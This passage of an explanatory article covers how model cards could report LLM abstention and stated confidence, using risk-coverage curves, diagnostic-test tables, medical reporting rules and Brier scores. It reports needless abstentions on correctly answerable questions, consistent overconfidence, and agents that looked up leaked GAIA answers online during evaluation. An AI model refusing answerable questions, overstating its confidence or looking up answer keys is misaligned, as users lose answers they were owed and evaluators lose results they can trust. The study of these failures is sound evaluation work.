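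The curves of two models in a real test crossed much as those of A and B did. In *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, Cacioli (2026) gave 20 models 524 items from a set of cognitive tests. After each answer, Cacioli asked whether the model would keep or withdraw it and whether it would bet on it. Together, the two responses give four levels of confidence.

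Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate overall than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, 94.3% to 92.7%, but at 80% coverage Sonnet 4.6 was ahead, 96.6% to 95.0%. Gemini's curve was almost flat because it kept nearly all of its answers and was correct about as often on the few it withdrew as on those it kept. The gap in overall accuracy is only about eight items, and with just four levels of confidence, the figures at 80% depend partly on how the analysis orders ties. The example shows that the curves can cross in practice, but it's weak evidence about which model is better.

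One of Cacioli's curves, for DeepSeek-R1, ran backwards. The model got 85.3% of all items right but only 11.3% of the tenth it was most confident about, a problem that overall accuracy does not reveal. It withdrew most of its answers, and 98.6% of the withdrawn answers were right. Reversing its ratings would have separated right answers from wrong ones very well, so R1 may have misunderstood the question about keeping answers.

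#### Coverage at a 5% error rate

In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested three interfaces that return probabilities: OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, Microsoft-Decision-1 and Perplexity Decider. For 1,000 requests in each of 51 languages, the systems had to choose which of 59 things the user wanted, such as setting an alarm. This tests sorting rather than factual knowledge, but a model card would need the same measurements.

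The researchers split the requests in half at random, chose a cutoff for each language that gave a 5% error rate on the first half, and applied it to the second. They repeated this 200 times. The table gives the average coverage on the second half and how often the error rate there exceeded 5%.

| Interface | English accuracy | English coverage | Average coverage, other 50 languages | Error rate above 5% |
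|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 78% | 57.8% | 40.5% | 48.9% of cases |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 88% | 81.1% | 63.1% | 52.7% of cases |
| Perplexity Decider | 88% | 86.7% | 67.8% | 51.2% of cases |

Microsoft's and Perplexity's interfaces had the same accuracy in English to the nearest percentage point, but Perplexity's could answer about six more requests per hundred at the same error target. An English-only figure would also have overstated coverage for most users, because coverage in English was 17 to 19 points higher than the average of the other languages on all three interfaces.

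The cutoffs gave average error rates of 5.1% to 5.2%, but about half missed the target, as expected when a cutoff is set right at the limit on a small sample. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure therefore leaves a safety margin, which reduces coverage.

Coverage can also drop sharply when a tester fixes the cutoff in advance. In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026), Kev-9B appeared to cover 12% of decisions at a 5% error rate when the researchers chose the cutoff using the same decisions they scored. With a cutoff from separate data, it covered 2%.

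A small change in the error target can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), three language models judged another model's answers to TriviaQA questions and could abstain when unsure. They covered 3%, 12% and 21% of the questions with a 5% error target, and 39%, 63% and 78% with a 10% target.

#### A prompt-only cutoff on factual questions

In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) had models list the information they needed for an answer and rate their confidence in each item. A model answered only if its average rating reached a cutoff. When the 11 models instead reasoned step by step and had to answer all 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, 13.1% of their answers were wrong.

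Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.8 lowered coverage only from 94.5% to 93.7%, and the error rate among answers only from 11.5% to 11.2%. At 0.9, coverage fell to 87.6% and the error rate to 10.3%. The ratings were bunched near the top of the scale, so most of the cutoffs had nearly the same effect.

When the models had to answer every question, they got 31% of the questions they declined at the 0.9 threshold wrong. If they had declined questions at random, that share would have been about 13%, so the ratings were informative. But the models would have answered more than two-thirds of the declined questions correctly.

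Şenol's figures are a poor basis for ranking the models. Eight of the 11, including the small Mistral 7B and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored between 89.0% and 89.2% when they answered directly. These models are unlikely to know equally much, so something about the test probably determined the scores.

The closed-book results quoted earlier from OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's model cards give at most one operating point per model, so none of them is a risk-coverage curve. Another card may include one.

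### Summarising the curve in one number

Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it, or AURC. *Hallucination Risk Evaluation Framework for Question-Answering in Video-Language Models* (2026) gives the calculation for N answers:

AURC = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N

Here r₁ is the error rate for the single most confident answer, r₂ is the error rate for the two most confident, and so on. A lower area is better because the curve plots error. Cacioli plots accuracy instead, which makes a higher area better, so developers who report an area in a model card have to specify which measure they plotted.

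Averaging the five error rates in the table above approximates the area under each model's curve, giving 22% for Model A and 33% for Model B. A's smaller area correctly reflects its lower error over most of the range, but the area depends on both how often a model is right and how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that was right 90% of the time and assigned confidence at random would have an area of about 10%, well below A's, even though its confidence scores would be useless for choosing which answers to trust.

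One attempted fix subtracts the area that the same answers would have if every right answer were ranked ahead of every wrong one. For A, that area is 13%, which leaves an excess of 9 points. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) points out that the excess still depends on accuracy.

Traub and colleagues also found that AURC gives too much weight to a few confident errors, because an error at the top of the list counts in every later average. With 100 answers, an error in first place adds 5.2 points to the area, while one in 50th place adds 0.7. When they compared two methods on CIFAR-10, the one with lower accuracy and a worse ranking got the better AURC. A few very confident errors among the other method's 446 were enough to reverse the order. The images behind these errors were ambiguous or mislabelled. Factual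 tests can also have wrong reference answers, and a model that confidently gives the true answer would be penalised in the same way.

Their replacement, AUGRC, averages the share of all questions answered wrongly at each level of coverage, instead of the share of answers that are wrong. An error in first place then counts about twice as much as one in 50th place, not seven times. If c is the accuracy with every question answered and d is the chance that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, then:

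AUGRC = (1 − d) × c × (1 − c) + (1 − c)² / 2

The first term comes from poor ranking, and the second would remain even if the ranking were perfect. For Model A, d is 0.80 and the terms are 4.8% and 8.0%, for a total of 12.8%. For Model B, d is 0.54 and the terms are 10.5% and 6.5%, for a total of 17.0%. B's second term is smaller, but its total is higher because it is much worse at separating its wrong answers from its right ones.

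In Traub and colleagues' comparison of 13 confidence methods, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of six image datasets. Researchers have since used AUGRC for language models, for example in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026). Unlike AURC, AUGRC always improves when accuracy or ranking improves and the other stays the same. But it still combines the two, so the 90% accurate model with random confidence would score 5% and beat A again. A reader who wants to evaluate the confidence scores needs c and d separately.

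### What to print

A developer comparing methods can use AUGRC, but a buyer needs to know how many questions a model can answer at an acceptable error rate, and the area under a curve doesn't show that. Traub and colleagues make a similar distinction and consider the error rate at a chosen coverage suitable for a specific application.

Model cards should therefore include the curve or, if there is no room for it, coverage at error rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, along with the accuracy when the model answers everything. In the example, A covers 20% of the questions at a 5% error rate and about 30% at 10%. B covers none at either rate, because even its most confident group of answers is wrong 30% of the time. On a test as hard as SimpleQA, many models may have little or no coverage at a 1% error rate. The card should still report that figure, and add the error rates at fixed levels of coverage, such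 as 25%, 50% and 80%.

A developer needs a large test to support the 1% figure. On the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified, a model would have to answer about 30% without error before the developer could say with 95% confidence that its error rate is at most 1%. If the model answers fewer, the card can still report the observed error rate as an estimate with a confidence interval.

The card also has to name the confidence signal and state whether the developer chose the cutoffs on separate questions. The same plot should mark the model's ordinary operating point, which is its coverage and error rate when it abstains without a set cutoff. If that point lies above the curve, the model's own abstentions leave a higher error rate than a simple cutoff would at the same coverage. On a digital card, readers could use the slider that Mitchell and colleagues proposed for decision thresholds to choose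 a coverage on the curve and see its error rate.

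## Treating abstention as a diagnostic test

Doctors judge a medical test by how many sick patients it detects and how many healthy ones it clears. Evaluators can judge a model's abstentions the same way, as a test for whether the model's answer would have been wrong. An "I don't know" counts as a positive result, and an answer counts as a negative one.

To find out what a model would have answered when it abstained, a tester runs every question twice, once with abstention allowed and once with an answer required. Each question then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the model abstained in the first run and whether its answer in the second was correct.

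| | Required answer is wrong | Required answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Model abstained | Error withheld | Needless abstention |
| Model answered | Error given | Correct answer given |

Sensitivity is the share of would-be errors that the model withheld. Specificity is the share of would-be correct answers that it gave. Neither is informative alone. For example, a model that declines everything has a sensitivity of 100%. A model that declined a random 30% of questions would have a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 70%. The two rates add up to 100% for any model that abstains at random, so the abstentions are worth little unless the sum is well above that.

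A user who has just received a reply needs the predictive values instead. The positive predictive value is the share of abstentions in which the model would have answered wrongly. The other abstentions were needless. The negative predictive value is the share of answers that are right, or 100% minus the error rate among answers.

### The effect of the question mix

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%, and is asked 1,000 questions. The columns differ only in how many questions the model would get wrong if it had to answer all of them.

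| | 75% would be wrong | 40% would be wrong | 10% would be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors withheld | 525 | 280 | 70 |
| Errors given | 225 | 120 | 30 |
| Needless abstentions | 25 | 60 | 90 |
| Correct answers given | 225 | 540 | 810 |
| Error rate among answers | 50% | 18% | 4% |
| Share of abstentions that were needless | 5% | 18% | 56% |

A lab that used the hardest set would report that half the model's answers were wrong, while a buyer who used the easiest set would find that 4% were wrong and that the model would have answered correctly on most of the questions where it abstained. The model is equally good at spotting its errors in all three columns.

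If p is the share of answers that would be wrong, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, all as fractions, then:

Error rate among answers = (1 − Se) × p / [(1 − Se) × p + Sp × (1 − p)]

A buyer could estimate p by requiring the model to answer a sample of their own questions, then take Se and Sp from a model card that reported them. A buyer with plenty of graded questions can skip the formula and measure the error rate directly.

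Measuring it directly is safer, because sensitivity and specificity can also change with the question mix. NATAP, a health advocacy site, reports figures from *Diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease using computed tomography angiography* (2019), a study of a scan for narrowed heart arteries. Positive scans were correct for 50.9% of patients with an estimated 7% chance of disease who tested positive, and for 82.7% of those with an estimated 67% chance. If the scan had been equally sensitive and specific in both groups, the second figure would have been about 97%. A formula estimated each patient's chance from age, sex and symptoms, so errors in the formula may explain part of the gap.

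A language model could show a similar shift. It may be unusually confident in its errors on easy questions, which would make its sensitivity lower there than on hard trivia.

### What medical reporting rules ask for

Medical researchers have had a checklist for this kind of study since 2003. Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *STARD 2015*, set out the current version, whose 30 items authors should cover in any report on a diagnostic test's accuracy. Four of them bear directly on abstention:

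- the full cross-table of test results against the true condition;
- each cutoff and the reason for it, with a note of whether the researchers chose it in advance or after exploring the data;
- how they handled indeterminate results, meaning those that are neither positive nor negative;
- the accuracy estimates with a measure of precision, such as 95% confidence intervals.

Readers can calculate any rate they need from the cross-table. The note on cutoffs matters because choosing a cutoff on the same data used to score the test can make the test look better than it is, as happened with Kev-9B's coverage. Under STARD, authors may use exploratory cutoffs but must label them.

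Confidence intervals matter even on a large test, because sensitivity is estimated only from the would-be errors. In the 10% column above, the test has 1,000 questions but only 100 would-be errors, so the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from about 60% to 78%.

Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, added or modified 18 items after consulting more than 240 people. Under the checklist, authors also report whether the condition appears in their data about as often as intended users would encounter it. By the same standard, a deliberately hard set like SimpleQA would need a clear warning about its question mix. The guideline covers medical AI, so developers don't have to follow it for a trivia test.

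The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives similar advice to companies that want to sell diagnostic tests. Its nonbinding *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) recommends reporting the cross-table, 95% confidence intervals, and each rate as both a fraction and a percentage, such as 490/500 and 98.0%. It also recommends accounting for every subject, including those left out of the analysis, and giving the number of ambiguous results separately for people with and without the condition.

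The FDA calls it inappropriate to discard equivocal diagnostic test results. It offers the option of calculating performance twice, counting them first as positive and then as negative. A model card could similarly report accuracy twice, counting abstentions first as wrong and then as right. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Sonnet 5 would score 46.9% and 73.5%. The difference between the two scores is its abstention rate, and 100% minus the second is its error rate.

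The FDA also advises against rechecking only the cases where a new test disagrees with an imperfect older one and then correcting the table, because two tests that agree can both be wrong. A developer who rechecked an answer key only where its model had lost a point would make a similar mistake. The corrections could only raise the model's score, and any wrong answers that matched a faulty key would stay hidden.

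Checklists haven't fixed medical reporting. Bossuyt and colleagues cite evidence that studies reported an average of only 1.4 more items after the first STARD checklist, which had 25. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* covers 114 studies published in *European Radiology* in 2015 and 2019. Fewer than 20% reported how they handled indeterminate results, and fewer than 20% gave the cross-table. Reviewers can sometimes rebuild the table from other figures, but *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis* found that many studies gave too few figures to do so.

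### What happens when inconclusive results disappear

In a different comparison, drawn from medical research on inconclusive results, the model is the test, its answer is the diagnosis, and "I don't know" is an unreadable scan. Reporting only the error rate among answers is like leaving the unreadable scans out of the study.

Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, use a study of CT scans for bladder cancer to show how much leaving out inconclusive results can raise reported accuracy. Of 747 scans, five failed for technical reasons and 111, or 15%, were inconclusive. Accuracy was 99% when the inconclusive scans were left out, but 84% when they were counted with the other valid results.

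Counting the inconclusive scans changed the figures for positive results even more. If the scan replaced the usual first examination, doctors would have to send patients with inconclusive results for further examination, just like those with positive ones. When both groups were counted as positive, the share who actually had cancer fell from 99% to 58%. Shinkins and colleagues also pooled reviews of 1,156 diagnostic studies and found that only 35% had adequately reported whether there were any inconclusive results.

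Georg Schuetz, Peter Schlattmann and Marc Dewey argued in the BMJ in 2012 for a three-by-two table, with rows for positive, negative and non-evaluable results and columns for patients with and without the disease. Schuetz's dissertation, *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise* (2013), summarises the evidence. The researchers found 120 eligible studies of CT scans of the heart's arteries, but only 26, with 2,298 patients, gave enough detail to build both this table and the usual two-by-two table. Including the non-evaluable scans lowered the pooled sensitivity from 98.2% to 92.7%.

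The second figure depends on a harsh rule called "intention to diagnose", which counts an unreadable scan as a missed case if the patient has the disease and as a false alarm if not. Ma, Suri and Chu (2014) object in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* that this can understate a test's quality. If scans that would have given wrong results are no more likely to be unreadable than others, dropping the unreadable ones leaves sensitivity and specificity unbiased. In a simulation with a true sensitivity of 70% and a tenth of results missing at random, the rule put sensitivity at about 61%. Dropping unreadable scans can still bias predictive values if sick and healthy patients have them at different rates.

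That defence of dropping results doesn't work for a language model, because its abstentions are useful only if they are not random. In the 40% column above, the model appears 82% accurate when its abstentions are excluded. It gave correct answers to 54% of all the questions, and would have been right on 60% if it had answered every one.

Counting every abstention as a failure would not solve the problem, because accuracy already does this. Model cards would do better to report abstentions in a separate row, as Schuetz and colleagues do for inconclusive test results.

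### Where the analogy breaks down

To determine whether a model that abstained would have been wrong, evaluators have to run it again with an instruction to answer, and that instruction may change what it says. Cancer tests don't have this problem, because the doctor's choice of test doesn't affect whether the patient has cancer.

In Kalai and colleagues' Nature experiment, the instruction to guess lowered o4-mini's accuracy from 20.6% to 20.2%. Accuracy could not have fallen unless some of the model's correct answers had changed. More answers may have changed than the 0.4-point drop suggests, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the totals.

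A tester can show these changes with the three-by-two table. The rows are the outcomes of the ordinary run (correct, wrong and abstained), and the columns are the outcomes of the run that required an answer (correct and wrong). If the model still refuses to answer in that run, the table needs a third column.

Totals from two separate runs aren't enough to fill in the cells. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8% under the same instruction. If every answer from the first run kept its grade, 5.8% of all questions were needless abstentions. Without that assumption, the totals are consistent with any share from 0% to 21.8%.

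Another way around the problem is to have the model answer first and then decide whether to withdraw its answer, as Cacioli did. This keeps the answer fixed, but a model may withdraw answers more or less often than it would have declined to give them.

Language models also lack a fixed cutoff like that of a blood test, where a laboratory can call every reading above a set number positive. In Moon's study, adding one line to the prompt changed abstention far more than the stated threshold did. Sensitivity and specificity therefore describe a model together with its prompt, so a developer who reports them has to include the prompt too.

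### How often models abstain needlessly

In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) had three small open models answer the same 1,000 questions with and without an instruction to abstain if the retrieved passages didn't contain enough information. The passages did contain the answers, but the instruction still cut the share of questions answered from 91.7% to 79.3%. Of the 378 answers the models withdrew, 54.2% had been wrong and 45.8% right.

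That is only a little better than chance. About 43% of the answers given without the rule were wrong, so if answers had been withdrawn at random, about 43% of those withdrawn would have been wrong. From these figures, the rule had a sensitivity of roughly 17% and a specificity of roughly 89%. Both rates are approximate because Setiawan graded by exact match, which can mark a correct answer wrong for its wording, and because the models could already abstain without the rule.

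Setiawan also measured the downside of stricter safeguards. When a passage supported a planted wrong answer, models with the abstention rule still answered 41.6% of the questions. Adding a second check, which compared each answer with the model's answer without any passages, cut this to 13.3%. But with good passages, the check also made the models abstain on 49.8% of the questions they had answered correctly under the rule alone.

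The table below gives the same rates for results described earlier in other terms. For Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, it counts only the abstentions that Kalai and colleagues' consistency check added, and treats the answers from the run without the check as the required answers. For GPT-5-mini, it assumes that no answer's grade changed between runs. Şenol's row uses the 0.9 cutoff. All the rates are calculated from rounded totals and could be off by a few points.

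| Model and test | Would-be error rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Abstentions that were needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, SimpleQA | 78% | 73% | 73% | 9% |
| Grok 4 with check, SimpleQA | 49% | 68% | 73% | 29% |
| GPT-5 with check, SimpleQA | 47% | 68% | 86% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with check, SimpleQA | 45% | 33% | 92% | 23% |
| Setiawan's three small models, retrieved passages | 43% | 17% | 89% | 46% |
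| Gemini 3 Pro with check, SimpleQA | 28% | 68% | 86% | 34% |
| Şenol's 11 models, TruthfulQA | 13% | 29% | 90% | 69% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro have the same sensitivity and specificity, but 19% of GPT-5's added abstentions were needless, compared with 34% of Gemini's. Gemini would have been wrong less often without the check, so the check had fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to withhold by mistake. Opus 4.5's sensitivity was low because it had declined a third of the questions before the check, which could then catch only the errors that remained.

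The question mix also makes it hard to interpret a result in *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025). The paper reports that a model trained to abstain had an "abstention precision", its counterpart of positive predictive value, of 56.7%, and describes this as barely better than chance. That is accurate if half the model's answers would be wrong. But if only 10% would be wrong, random abstentions would be justified 10% of the time, and the model in the worked example, with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%, would have a positive predictive value of only 44%.

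## Scoring stated confidence as forecasters do

A model that can only answer or abstain makes the same choice for all its users. Weather forecasters avoid this by publishing probabilities. At a 30% chance of rain, a builder may put off pouring concrete while a hiker sets out anyway. A model that states its confidence in each answer similarly lets users decide whether to rely on it, as long as the stated confidence is accurate.

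Meteorologists score forecasts over many days because one dry day doesn't show that a forecast of a 30% chance of rain was wrong. Evaluators can score a language model the same way by asking for a probability with every answer and checking which answers were right.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

The American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known score in 1950. If p is the stated probability as a fraction, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then:

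Brier score = average of (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. A model that gives 50% confidence for every answer scores 0.25, however many it gets right. Brier's original formula also counts the opposite outcome, which doubles the score, so a model card has to specify which version it uses.

The logarithmic score is −ln(p) for a right answer and −ln(1 − p) for a wrong one, and lower is again better. Its penalty for extreme confidence in a wrong answer is much larger than the Brier score's. Wrong answers at 99% and 99.9% confidence score 4.6 and 6.9, while their Brier scores are almost the same (0.98 and 0.998). A single wrong answer at 100% confidence makes the logarithmic score infinite, which is a problem when scoring language models that sometimes claim certainty.

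### Why honest probabilities score best

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best average score by stating the probability they really believe. Suppose an answer has probability q of being right and the model states p. Its average Brier score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Only the last term depends on p, and it is zero when p equals q. If q is 60%, stating 60% scores 0.24 on average, 90% scores 0.33 and 100% scores 0.40. The logarithmic score is also proper, since its average, −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), is lowest when p equals q.

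Squaring the gap between p and y keeps the model from gaining by exaggerating its confidence. If evaluators averaged the plain gap instead, the same model would score 0.48 by honestly stating 60% and a better 0.40 by stating 100%.

Unlike weather forecasters, who can't choose the weather, a model chooses the answer it then rates. It could therefore get a perfect Brier score by answering every question wrongly with 0% confidence. The OpenAI preprint makes a similar point about calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. If a model always states 0% confidence, its calibration error is zero when all its answers are wrong and at its maximum when they are all right. Developers therefore need to report accuracy alongside either measure.

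### Calibrated but uninformative

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. Sort the N answers into groups by stated probability. In group k, let n be the number of answers, p the stated probability and o the share that were right, and let ō be the share right overall. Then:

Brier score = Σ nₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² / N − Σ nₖ(oₖ − ō)² / N + ō(1 − ō)

The first part, reliability, measures miscalibration, so lower is better despite its name. The second, resolution, measures how much accuracy differs between the groups, and higher is better. The last, uncertainty, is the score the model would get if it gave its overall accuracy as its confidence every time.

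Forecasters also compare a score with a baseline, often the long-run frequency of rain. The skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the baseline's. A perfect forecaster gets 1, and one who only matches the baseline gets 0. The table uses each model's overall accuracy as its baseline. All three models are right 60% of the time, and the last two each split their questions in half.

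| What the model says | How often it is right | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 60% | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 90% or 30% | 90% or 30% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| 100% or 80% | 90% or 30% | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.28 | −0.17 |

Suppose two perfectly calibrated models each answer 60% of questions correctly. One states 60% confidence in every answer, so its users can't tell which answers to trust. The other states 90% confidence in half its answers and 30% in the rest, so its users can rely on the first half, with a 10% error rate, and check the others.

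The model that gives confidences of 100% or 80% separates its answers equally well but has the worst Brier score, because it is badly overconfident. A developer could correct the overconfidence by relabelling 100% as 90% and 80% as 30%. Relabelling can't help the model that always gives 60%, because its right and wrong answers all have the same label.

A reliability diagram plots the share of right answers against stated confidence. Points on the diagonal show perfect calibration, and points below it show overconfidence. The model that always says 60% has a single point, and the one that says 90% or 30% has two, all on the diagonal. Readers also need to know how many answers each point represents. With 20 answers at 90% confidence, a perfectly calibrated model has about a 13% chance of getting 16 or fewer right, so a point at 80% accuracy would be weak evidence of overconfidence.

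### From SimpleQA to Humanity's Last Exam

In 2024, Wei and colleagues asked OpenAI models to answer SimpleQA questions with their best guess and a percentage for their confidence. Answers with higher stated confidence were right more often, but the models consistently overstated their confidence. GPT-4o was better calibrated than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and o1-preview was better calibrated than o1-mini. When the researchers asked each question 100 times, the frequency of o1-preview's most common answer roughly matched that answer's accuracy, so frequency was a better guide to accuracy than the model's stated confidence.

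*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) used the same approach on expert-level academic questions. It reports a root-mean-square calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by confidence, squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each, averages the squares and takes the root. All the models in its first results had high errors. Scale AI later published figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Calibration error |
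|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83% |
| o3-mini | 13.4% | 96% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57% |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34% |

The improvement from o1 to o3 came mostly from lower stated confidence, which fell by 38 points while accuracy rose by 12. For three of the models, however, the reported calibration error is smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, even allowing for rounding. That is impossible for this kind of calibration error, so the calculation may have left out some answers.

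Mistakes in a test can also make a model look overconfident. *HLE-Verified* (2026) revised faulty items in Humanity's Last Exam, which cut Gemini 3 Pro's calibration error from 56% to 49%. On the revised items alone, the model's accuracy rose from 19% to 49% and its calibration error fell from 74% to 45%. Accuracy rose by almost as much as calibration error fell, which is what we would expect if the model's confidence had barely changed.

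### A Brier score for 15 models

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions. The topics included mathematics, spatial reasoning and the exact wording of well-known books, and some questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. A blind guess among the four options, with an honest 25% confidence, would score 0.1875 on average. Five of the 15 models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

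Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best Brier score among the models, 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. This near-tie reveals little about the quality of their confidence ratings, as a different baseline shows. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% of the questions right, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. The volunteer got 70.5% right and would have scored 0.208 by always stating 70.5%. Relative to these baselines, their skill scores are about 0.28 and 0.50. Gemini's Brier score therefore owed more to accuracy, and less to knowing which answers were doubtful, than the volunteer's did.

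ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence. If they had left refusals out, models that refused the hardest questions would have looked better calibrated. Many of the refusals had nothing to do with doubt, because models were declining to reproduce text from copyrighted books.

### Calibration improved more than discrimination

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University measured calibration and discrimination separately for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The work was part of their Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). The models worked as agents, using tools to carry out tasks, so the results don't apply directly to closed-book questions.

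The researchers used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that can require web browsing, files and code. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the team used only the 26 of its 50 airline tasks that had no known errors. Each model attempted every task five times, and the researchers asked it afterwards to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

The calibration score is 1 minus the average gap between confidence and success rate across bins. The discrimination score is the probability that a success gets a higher confidence rating than a failure (0.5 is random). The third score is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better on all three.

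The table uses figures from Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA and its pages for single models, such as *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. An asterisk marks figures calculated from the published ones. The skill scores compare each model's stated confidence with a baseline that always states that model's average success rate.

| Model and release date | Test | Success rate | Calibration | Discrimination | Skill score* |
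|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | GAIA | 12.9% | 0.38 | 0.73 | −3.5 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GAIA | 33.2% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | GAIA | 62.8% | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.33 | 0.41 | −2.8 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | τ-bench | 60%* | 0.73 | 0.57 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.0 |

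Calibration improved greatly on both tests. On GAIA, discrimination hardly changed between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5. The most accurate agent on that test, with a 79.2% success rate, had the lowest discrimination of the 15 agents, at 0.57. This may be because its mistakes on the tasks it still failed were hard to notice.

Princeton University's *Key Findings* page has the heading "Calibration Improves, but Discrimination Stagnates". That describes the results on GAIA better than those on τ-bench, where Rabanser and colleagues found that discrimination had generally improved in recent models. But the τ-bench results come from only 26 tasks, and when the researchers plotted accuracy against coverage for them, most models' confidence ratings were no better than random for choosing which results to keep.

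Some of the improvement in calibration may reflect higher accuracy. If Claude 3 Haiku was overconfident at every level, its GAIA scores imply that its average stated confidence was about 75%. A model that always gave 75% as its confidence and succeeded as often as GPT-5.5 would match GPT-5.5's calibration score of 0.88. GPT-5.5's ratings must have varied, because its discrimination was well above chance, but its calibration score alone doesn't show this. Its skill scores are close to zero, so by the Brier score its ratings were only slightly better than always giving its average success rate.

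Leaked answers can also distort confidence results, since an agent that finds an answer key has good reason to be confident. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, agents in earlier runs sometimes looked up GAIA's answers on websites that hosted copies. The team blocked common sources of the copies and closed two other leaks before the final results.

### What a card would need to print

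A developer that wants readers to judge a model's stated confidence should print:

- the exact confidence prompt, and whether the model gave its rating with the answer or afterwards;
- a reliability diagram, with the number of answers behind each point;
- the Brier score, its formula and its three parts;
- the accuracy, the baseline and the skill score;
- how the evaluators counted refusals and replies without a readable number.

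A model card could replace most of these scores and charts with a small table. If the prompt restricts stated confidence to multiples of 10%, the table needs 11 rows, from 0% to 100%, each with the number of answers and how many were right. Readers could then calculate the Brier score and its components, draw the reliability diagram and plot a risk-coverage curve.

### Prompts, bins and users

Stated confidence depends on how evaluators ask for it. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite earlier evidence that prompt design substantially affects calibration. Their own prompt defines 25 as a random guess, and nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's ratings fell near 25% or between 80% and 100%. Rabanser and colleagues instead ask the agent to consider whether it ran into errors, and they describe 81 to 100 as "very confident". If the agent doesn't give a readable number, their software estimates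 one from the number of errors during the task. A difference in results between the two studies could therefore come from the prompts alone.

The choice of bins can hide miscalibration completely. Suppose a model states 65% confidence in half its answers and gets 50% of them right, and states 75% confidence in the other half and gets 90% right. If the two groups go in separate bins, the calibration error is 15 points. If one bin covers 60% to 80%, average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the error is zero.

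Researchers sort stated confidence into bins in different ways. Wei and colleagues used 15 equal ranges, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues used 10. *AssertBench* (2025) puts 50 answers in each bin, and *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of mathematical proofs, uses a setting of 40. The total Brier score can be calculated without bins, but Murphy's three parts add up to it exactly only if all the answers in each bin have the same stated probability.

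High stated confidence also does little to screen out errors. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* reports that models from six labs stated confidence above 80 for 120 of their 167 wrong answers (72%). *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) found that models given SimpleQA's confidence prompt gave high ratings to wrong answers and near-zero ratings when they said they didn't know. It concludes that the rating adds little to what the model has already said in words.

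Most chatbot users never see a probability. Some would ignore it if they did, which is one reason the OpenAI preprint suggests that withholding a low-confidence answer may be better than showing it with a warning. Good calibration on a test helps these users only if the product shows them the probability or uses it to decide when to abstain.

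## Checking whether reported rates can be compared

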